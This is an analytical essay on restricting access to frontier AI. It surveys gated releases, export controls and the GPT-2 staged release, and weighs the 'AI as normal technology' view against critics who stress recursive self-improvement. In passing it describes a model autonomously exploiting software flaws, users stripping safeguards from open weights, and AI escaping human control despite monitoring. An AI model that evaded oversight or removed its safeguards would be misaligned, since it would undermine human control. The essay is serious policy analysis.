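# Whether Novelty or Rapid Progress Justifies Restricting Access to Advanced AI

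## What restricting access means and which reasons are given for it

An access restriction is any company or government rule that limits who may use an AI model or which of its abilities they may use. For years such rules were light. A company tested a new model, trained it to refuse some requests and then offered it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it for general sale. OpenAI and Google have since released some of their strongest models to selected users first, and in June the US government began to decide who could use certain systems. All of these are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

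People who defend restricting access often argue that AI is a new kind of thing or that it is improving fast. How much either reason can justify depends partly on the restriction, which could be anything from refusing to answer a question to imposing a ban.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further, at small cost. Licence terms do little to prevent prohibited uses. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

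Several arrangements lie between the two poles. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted release into six levels: systems that only the developer can use, staged release, hosted services, programming interfaces, downloadable models, and fully open models, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. She argued that openness makes outside research and auditing easier but control harder, while keeping systems closed concentrates power in the few companies able to build them.

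### The forms of restriction, from mildest to strictest

The mildest form of restriction leaves a model open to everyone but blocks certain requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted queries on some topics to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that the filter would sometimes catch harmless requests. The developer imposes this kind of limit on topics rather than people, but it mostly affects those with a legitimate reason to ask, such as security researchers.

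Identity checks let such people regain access. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which had three levels in mid-2026. Every user of its GPT-5.5 model could review and patch code. Verified defenders could also analyse malware with fewer refusals. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people who had a system owner's permission to attack the system as a test. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must show government identification and, since September 1, 2026, must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey or revert to ordinary access. The scheme excludes anyone who cannot or will not prove who they are. It also excludes the customers of approved firms, because OpenAI forbids resale. A security company may use the model to test a client's network if the client agrees, but may not pass the model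 on.

In a gated release, also called trusted access, the developer offers the whole model only to users it has selected or vetted. OpenAI's identity checks partly fit this description, because OpenAI does not approve every applicant. Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example. Anthropic chose a set of large technology companies, a bank and the maintainers of important software, and everyone else had to wait, however trustworthy they were. Solaiman noted that gating works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can revoke access, though even there users can share passwords or screens. Once approved users can download the model, gating is unreliable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

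Withholding a model's weights is hard to rank by strictness, because a company can keep the weights private and still sell access worldwide. It excludes only people who want to run the model on their own machines, alter it or study its internals. But it makes the milder measures enforceable and lets the developer tighten them later.

Governments impose the remaining forms, or ask companies to. Under government review, officials examine a model before its general release. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the request of President Trump's administration. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reported that about 20 partners approved by Washington could use it at first. Everyone else, including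 paying customers, had to wait for the review to end.

Export controls restrict access by location or nationality, so they exclude foreigners regardless of what they want to use the model for. The US government applied them to two models in June 2026. Licensing would bar anyone from offering, or perhaps using, a model above some threshold without a permit, which would exclude those who could not meet the conditions or afford to comply. Prohibition excludes everyone, including people who would have used the model for defence.

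### Access and development

Most of these measures still let the developer use its model and build a better one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. The company also planned to use what it learned from the withheld model when releasing later ones.

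A limit on development would apply to the research itself, for example by capping the computing power used in training or by pausing training altogether. Licensing and prohibition can limit either access or development, depending on whether the law covers using a model or making one. The difference matters particularly for the argument from rapid progress, because restricting access can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but does not by itself slow the arrival of the next one.

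### Dual use, marginal risk and the offence-defence balance

A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that finds security flaws is an example, because a maintainer needs the same information to repair a flaw as a thief needs to exploit it. Knowing that a technology is dual-use therefore does very little to settle whether to restrict it.

Two further ideas are more useful for judging whether to restrict a model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a thief can find the same software flaw with a free program or a rival's open-weight model, restricting one company's model removes little danger. The offence-defence balance is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. For software flaws, this may depend on whether maintainers can find flaws and distribute fixes faster than attackers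 can write working exploits. A model might add a great deal to what attackers can do and still help defenders more, so the two ideas can support different conclusions.

### Three arguments for restriction

According to the novelty argument, AI warrants restriction because it is unlike earlier technologies and its harms are poorly known. Solaiman reasoned partly this way when she wrote that people were still discovering uses and misuses of generative AI because it was relatively new, and that waiting for long-term evidence was not feasible with powerful systems. She asked only that developers choose their release methods carefully, but others could draw a much stricter conclusion from the same premise.

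The trajectory argument is that access should be restricted now because of the abilities AI is on course to have. Özcan and colleagues conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They argued that, with capabilities advancing so quickly, waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake". This argument rests on a forecast, so the present model may be fairly safe.

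The demonstrated-capability argument for restricting access applies to a specific model that has done something dangerous in tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and gave this as its reason for limiting the release. It added that its existing safety policy had not required the decision.

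One of these arguments can apply when the other doesn't. A new technology may be harmless, as GPT-2, the subject of the next part, largely turned out to be, while a familiar one may be growing dangerous. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the Mythos release, attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. AI coding assistants were already an ordinary product by then, but they had become better.

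The arguments also differ in which models they cover and what would weaken or defeat them. The argument from novelty, if it justifies anything, applies to weak models as much as strong ones, and it loses force as people gain experience. An argument from the trajectory of progress can cover models nobody has built yet, but it fails if progress stalls or takes a less dangerous direction. An argument from a demonstrated capability supports limits on one model, often on one set of topics, and it weakens if safeguards reliably block that capability or if it is already available elsewhere.

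In practice, people combine these reasons. Anthropic, for example, listed the flaws its model had found and then warned that "given the rate of AI progress" such abilities would soon spread, which adds an argument about future progress to one about a demonstrated capability.

### GPT-2, the first staged release of a language model

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, it produced reasonable text only about half the time. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

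OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, spam and phishing, and "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size, and withheld the large model's weights, training data and training code. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but it does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that others could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while researchers discussed what to do.

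In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study the effects of each before the next appeared. That month it released a model with 345 million weights and gave selected partners the larger ones. OpenAI judged that many groups could already train something similar to the May model. By August, when it released a version with 774 million weights, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November.

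The partners' findings were mixed. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible after a person had picked out the better samples, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a useful detector might need at least 99.9% accuracy.

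However, OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers also gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller model already public. OpenAI treated this small gap as a reason to release the full model. This is reasoning about marginal risk, though the company did not use the term.

It is hard to tell how much the staged release achieved. Nine quiet months would be expected whether GPT-2 was nearly harmless or holding back the strongest version had worked. Other developers helped to keep it back, since as of August 2019 none of the groups able to build a full-size model had published one. The stronger evidence comes from after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. The Decoder's retrospective reports that the feared harms never materialised. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen,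 who thought the staging was of little use because the work was so easy to replicate, but possibly valuable as a precedent. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as later models produced more reliable text, and GPT-2's record cannot show whether that was wrong.

### Turning points of 2026

- February: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber, to which it adds further identity tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.
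- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected defenders.
- June 2: President Trump issues an executive order on AI, and Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 with access to Mythos Preview.
- June 9: Anthropic opens a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, less than three months after the restricted one, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.
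- June 12: A US export directive closes Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5, to foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends access to both.
- June 26: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol, and hours later Anthropic announces government approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
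- September 30: Google starts Gemini 4 Argon with a small group focused on cyber defence, reports Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.
- October 6: Anthropic introduces three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.
- October 13: Google opens Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, announces Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*.
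- November 5: OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, with stricter guardrails against misuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).
- November 9: Anthropic releases one model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply, as set out in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

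## The case that AI is a normal technology and access should stay open

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They have since extended it, over several essays, into a detailed case for keeping access to AI open.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes three claims. The first is that present AI is a tool that people control. The second is that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with its largest effects arriving over decades. The third is that governments should treat AI as they treat other powerful tools, using ordinary policy rather than drastic measures. All three oppose the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

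A "normal" technology in this sense can be as important as electricity or the internet, and its effects can be unpredictable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, pointed out that cars and social media had effects nobody could have worked out from the machinery alone, and that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. People who make the novelty argument conclude from much the same uncertainty that access should be limited, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should get better at absorbing surprises, because it cannot list them in advance.

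The case for keeping access open depends heavily on the prediction that AI will be a normal technology. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said this framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Why the effects of AI lag behind its abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to a changed society into four stages. The examples below for each stage come from Narayanan's slide talk *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay.

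| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing power is costly |
| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably, and some failures appear only in real use |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
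| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Extreme personalisation | Firms must reorganise; laws and norms must change |

Self-driving cars illustrate the second stage. By playing against itself, AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let them onto more roads and driving on more roads produced better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could let an unready car practise freely in traffic. In medicine, Epic, a maker of health-records software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis before it was ready. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

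Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The figures are too old to describe present use, but they show that many people can try a tool without relying on it. Diffusion is even slower than adoption. Electric power made little difference to factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

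If benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, society has time to act and many points at which to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so their argument also responds to proposals to restrict access because of AI's rapid progress. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) later admitted, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. Harm during a test occurs before the system reaches any of the later stages at which society could act.

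### Why misuse needs a different argument

The four stages describe how institutions absorb a tool, but a thief has no staff to retrain or regulator to satisfy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic argument but held that AI's dangers are abnormal, because AI develops abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thought this might justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling some products.

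Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They granted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. Their case on misuse therefore rests on the offence-defence balance and on whether society can build up its defences. Their work does not support citing slow diffusion as a reason not to worry about AI-assisted hacking.

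Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their 2025 essay why they want those defences outside the model. Suppose that a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email to a company's employee. The request could equally come from a marketing department, and it contains no sign of the stolen passwords the criminal plans to use next. The model therefore can't refuse the criminal without also refusing honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings, operating-system security and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

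This reasoning is most convincing for tasks that look harmless individually, and less convincing for a request to write a working attack on a popular web browser, where the danger is clear from the request itself. Security professionals have good reasons to ask for that, but an identity check can supply some of the context the model lacks.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan name three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, restricting people because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred or been demonstrated. It burdens people who did not cause the harm, such as a company whose tool a stranger might misuse and the people who would have used that tool well. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. These are matters of degree, and a measure need not have all three.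 The more marks it has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

They placed voluntary government testing before a model's release low on the scale, and thought that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. They considered export controls on chips a modest intervention about which reasonable people could disagree. Licensing regimes that gave officials continuing authority over which models could be released ranked much higher, as did restrictions on open-weight models.

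The export directive of June 2026, issued after they wrote, would rank high on this test. Officials imposed it by executive action after learning of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and in practice it burdened every user of the two models, whatever their conduct. The test is much less useful for judging Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. That decision was precautionary and burdened many innocent users, but a company doesn't bypass a legislature by choosing its customers.

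In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also argued that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI could not settle the matter, because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base them on. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thought the great merit of the word "normal" was that it puts the burden of proof on those who call AI exceptional. That seems fair as a starting point. But the burden can be met, and a demonstrated capability provides evidence that a general appeal to novelty does not. Without reliable risk estimates, nobody can show that the risk is small either.

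### One chokepoint

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. For AI it includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing weights. Kapoor and Narayanan object that it relies entirely on controlling the supply of capable models, so everything it protects is exposed if that control fails. It could fail because someone steals a model's weights, a rival trains an equivalent, or a technical advance makes training cheap.

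Nuclear controls were costly, but governments at least had enriched uranium to guard. Supporters of open access argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public knowledge and well-funded adversaries can match the leading models within months. Governments can restrict advanced chips because they are physical, but people can still download or rent access to a capable model that someone else has trained, so chip limits do much less to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

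A government that insisted on nonproliferation would then have to tighten it. It would need to restrict open-weight models, then commercial access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. This is a slippery-slope argument, and a government could adopt a short testing period and go no further. The request is still reasonable, because a measure that works for only a few months creates pressure for a stronger one.

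The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises a related question about open-weight models, which is whether restricting access through one provider controls a capability at all or only determines who can use it easily and who must find another route. The 2025 essay added drawbacks that arise even while the controls work. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through the world's copies of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. According to Narayanan, holding a capability back also makes the shock more sudden when it becomes available.

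### The precedent of automated bug-finding

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example comes from computer security. Security researchers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. They also use symbolic execution engines, which treat the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and work out which values would put the software into a faulty state. Both kinds of tool have for years found flaws on a scale that no person can match, and anyone could download them.

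Bug-finding tools improved security. Attackers and software developers both had them, but the developers had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Defenders also funded much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already absorbed one jump from human to vastly superhuman bug-finding without extraordinary measures, and they ask why the additional abilities of language models should require them.

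One answer is that the additional abilities include work that used to need an expert. A fuzzer typically reports that a program crashed, and a skilled person must then work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the attack. Claude Mythos Preview did both steps without human help. The fuzzing precedent is good evidence that wide access to a powerful search tool can favour defenders, but weaker evidence about a system that can also exploit what it finds. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves singled out cyberattack as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously.

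### The resilience programme

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital with tested backups is better off whether a criminal used a restricted model, a free one or none. For cyber risk, Kapoor and Narayanan propose or endorse:

- using AI to stage mock attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems, so that they find their weaknesses first
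- bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, for far more than technology companies' products
- early-warning systems, and a government hub that quickly passes on what organisations need to know to protect themselves

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) also proposed incentives for software developers to adopt AI for defence, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a duty to report harmful incidents.

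For biological risk, the programme concentrates on what an attacker must do after reading the instructions: obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire the hands-on skill that written guides leave out. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore have companies screen orders for synthetic biology products more thoroughly and governments track access to dangerous materials. AI could help assess how risky new compounds are, and trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with its help to find gaps in these defences. The approach looks stronger here than in cybersecurity because the physical steps slow an attacker down and give defenders several chances to intervene, whereas a cyberattack may need only a computer.

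Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme would be worth doing whatever one's view of AI. The exceptions include promoting competition through open model releases and making AI widely available for defence. They acknowledged that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever appeared. They recommended pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, which makes openness the most conditional part of the programme.

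### The Stimson Center's argument about power

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published on June 29 by the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, makes a similar but more political case. It warns that gated releases, strict safeguards and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and federal agencies. Those companies then decide who may use the best models and which questions the models will answer. Governments also gain power over the companies. The June directive followed a public quarrel over the military use of Claude, which raised the suspicion that officials could use safety measures to discipline a company. The directive also showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at will, which gave them a reason to adopt Chinese models instead.

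Ohm complained that Narayanan and Kapoor relied too much on resilience as a catch-all and said too little about how AI strengthens those who are already too powerful.

The Stimson Center's second charge is that restriction diverts money and attention from resilience. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million for 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting civilian networks. The cut is hard to reconcile with alarm about AI-assisted hacking, but it does not show that restricting models diverts resources. Restricting a model costs the government very little, and nothing suggests the agency would have kept its money if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Anthropic also gave defenders funding and free use of its models as part of the restricted release. The charge about concentrated power is better supported,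 since the June directive is an example. Even so, the Stimson Center allowed that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos" because the model was the first of its kind.

### Whether defences can be built in time

The case depends on society building resilience about as fast as dangerous abilities spread, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this will not happen by itself. In May 2026 they recalled that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites for a period in the early internet, and they did not expect a smooth transition this time. They said schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They added that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, though open-weight models were only months behind.

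They also described the federal government as bad at the legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies that resilience requires, because it has accumulated procedures and veto points for decades. They could not point to any concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and audits. Six months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still called resilience "the most neglected component today" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

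Their own account of diffusion makes the difficulty worse. Most defenders are organisations. A hospital that wants to use AI to protect itself has to find the money, train people, test each repair and take equipment out of service to install it. The same delays make AI's economic effects gradual, which is reassuring about jobs, but they are worrying for security because attackers avoid most of them.

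Several observers think the gap is already wide. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) described "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. AI might let a well-equipped company prove mathematically that its code is free of certain flaws, but the paper argued that this was unrealistic for most companies. Eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos, three prominent security experts said in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations were unprepared. In September, *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi) judged that the United States lacked the defences to counter Chinese hacking and needed to rebuild federal capacity.

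All this is compatible with a more hopeful view of the long run. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects AI to favour attackers at first and defenders later. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that policy can shape the balance between them. But an eventual advantage for defenders would do little to help organisations attacked before then.

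In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". In September 2026 they wrote that AI agents might plausibly upset that balance, though they were uncertain whether this had happened yet. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI's cybersecurity abilities could improve, and that urgent action was warranted. If the balance has changed, then by their own condition one of their main reasons for leaving access open no longer applies to cybersecurity.

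Slow defence would not mean that restriction works better. If a comparable model becomes freely available within a year, a hospital that needs three years to replace its old software is exposed with or without restrictions. A delay of some months helps the makers of widely used software more, because they are relatively few and well staffed, and their repairs can protect millions of users once installed. A government could also use the delay to prepare. A summer 2026 article in Lawfare urged the administration to hire technical talent, build resilience and set up standard tests for open models before the next such system arrived. The slow pace of defence therefore weakens the claim that resilience makes access limits unnecessary, but resilience is still needed as much as before.

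## The case that AI differs in kind and access must be controlled

Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectations on electricity, cars and bug-finding software, which society had time to absorb. Their critics think these are poor guides to AI. Electric motors never developed abilities their manufacturers didn't expect, and no earlier technology could design its own successor. If AI can do both, a society that waits for harm before acting may act too late. Some of the critics' arguments concern who may use AI, and others concern whether anyone should build it. An argument for restricting use may do little to justify restricting development, and vice versa.

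### Normal economic effects and abnormal risks

In May 2026, Thompson wrote that AI's economic record looked normal so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. Earlier technologies had also brought bubbles, monopolies and arms races between attackers and defenders. But Thompson acknowledged that this comparison might be wrong. Cars never turned themselves into fighter jets, he pointed out, but if those who expect superintelligence are right, AI that improves itself could soon acquire abilities that strain the economy, the law and government.

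Narayanan and Kapoor accept that technologies have unforeseen effects, but AI can also have unforeseen abilities. A new car, whatever its effects on cities, did what its designers built it to do. Developers train a language model in broad skills and find out afterwards what it can do with them. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with its skill at coding, so a company that wanted only a better programmer might have ended up with much the same model. This makes ordinary regulation hard to apply, because it usually starts from a product's purpose. A medicines agency, for example, knows what to examine because companies have to tell it that they are selling a medicine.

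Unplanned abilities are a good reason to test a model before release, particularly an open-weight one, but a weaker reason to restrict it indefinitely. If testers find a dangerous ability, the developer can limit it and cite the test as grounds. If they search thoroughly and find nothing, the case for withholding the model rests on what they might have missed, and that argument would apply to every model ever released.

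### Where the AI Futures Project disagrees

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a more sweeping reply to "AI as Normal Technology" and disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advanced AI will spread slowly. The AI Futures Project replied that they had looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a tool to predict sepsis, when the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without waiting for the hospital to buy anything, and in one study the group cited, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses the tool, so they don't show that people rely on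 it. The group's more important claim is that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most. If AI companies immediately use each new model for research, slow adoption in hospitals and factories will hardly delay the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are limits on how fast AI can progress, and cite the slow development of self-driving cars. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, as the AI Futures Project pointed out, so the delay probably reflects how much data the software needed. The group expects AI to need less data as it improves. That is plausible, though the example shows only that faster learning is possible, not when AI will achieve it. Both sides expect AI's share of AI research to grow gradually, but the AI Futures Project argued that continuous growth can still be dangerously fast.

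The dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is partly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can be measured on one scale. The AI Futures Project replied that size can't be either, since height, weight and volume give different rankings, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since better methods have repeatedly produced better forecasters, and someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits.

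The most important thesis for access is that people can keep AI safe through control alone, without also relying on alignment, which means making the system try to do what its developers intend. Control means audits, monitoring and limited permissions, which are supposed to work whatever the system is trying to do. The AI Futures Project values control while AI is close to human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity more time. It doubts that control would hold against something much more capable. A good password stops ordinary thieves but not a determined foreign intelligence service, and spy agencies facing such opponents also work to ensure that their own agents are loyal. AI can be handed out much like other powerful tools if control holds, but the user's good intentions are little protection if it fails.

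The remaining theses concern what to do under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, unlike nuclear war, because research might yet show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project answered that forecasters can't agree about nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also recalled early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic unlikely because it required unproven assumptions. That example benefits from hindsight, and the group acknowledged that the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 came to nothing. Still, the group is right that deep uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if we were sure of safety.

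Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to plan for what might come after the world they describe. The AI Futures Project guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electrification that they had a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. It argued that even a gap that long would only leave the problem to the next generation, as earlier generations did with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

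Even so, the group was not enthusiastic about closing models to the public. It did not recommend banning open-weight AI while leaving companies alone, because it expected company models to become dangerous long before open ones. It considered Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and shared their support for transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but it rejected their claim that wide availability makes society more resilient. It suggested that a government that suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

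### AI that helps to build better AI

The group's central disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor concerns recursive self-improvement. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A model that does some of this work well shortens the time needed to build its successor, which does more of the work and does it better. The AI Futures Project expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models that make today's judgments about AI's limits irrelevant. Thompson reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of reaching the threshold by 2028 at 60%.

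AI already helps to build better AI, though no model can yet build its successor without human intervention. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

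The argument against waiting for harm rests on the shrinking interval between models. Suppose a government needs eighteen months after a serious incident to pass a law and enforce it. If a new generation of models appears every year, the law will arrive one generation after the model that caused the harm. If one appears every three months, it will arrive six generations later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He noted that four years earlier AI could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that it now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. In a harsher version of the argument, a system escapes human control altogether and leaves nobody able to pass the law.

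Narayanan and Kapoor had doubts about AI speeding up its own development, because AI developers already relied heavily on AI and more papers in a field can make it harder for new ideas to break through. They may be right that friction will slow this feedback loop in its later stages. Their arguments are less reassuring about the next few years, because if the pace of progress doubled a few times before the loop stalled, AI would still advance faster than most legislatures could respond.

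However, the loop runs inside AI companies, on models that their own staff use, so the developers' access matters most here. Withholding a model from the public doesn't interrupt the loop, and could widen the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else knows to prepare for.

### What the main proposals would restrict

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed deterrence between states that might race for superintelligence, investment in national competitiveness, and nonproliferation. Nonproliferation is meant to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched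 uranium, so that they can stop smuggling. Developers would guard model weights against spies and disloyal employees, and build safeguards into their models so that criminals could not get help with such weapons or attacks simply by asking.

These are mainly controls on access, and they support one another. Guarding the weights does little to prevent misuse if the model answers any question, and a thief who copies the weights can strip out the safeguards.

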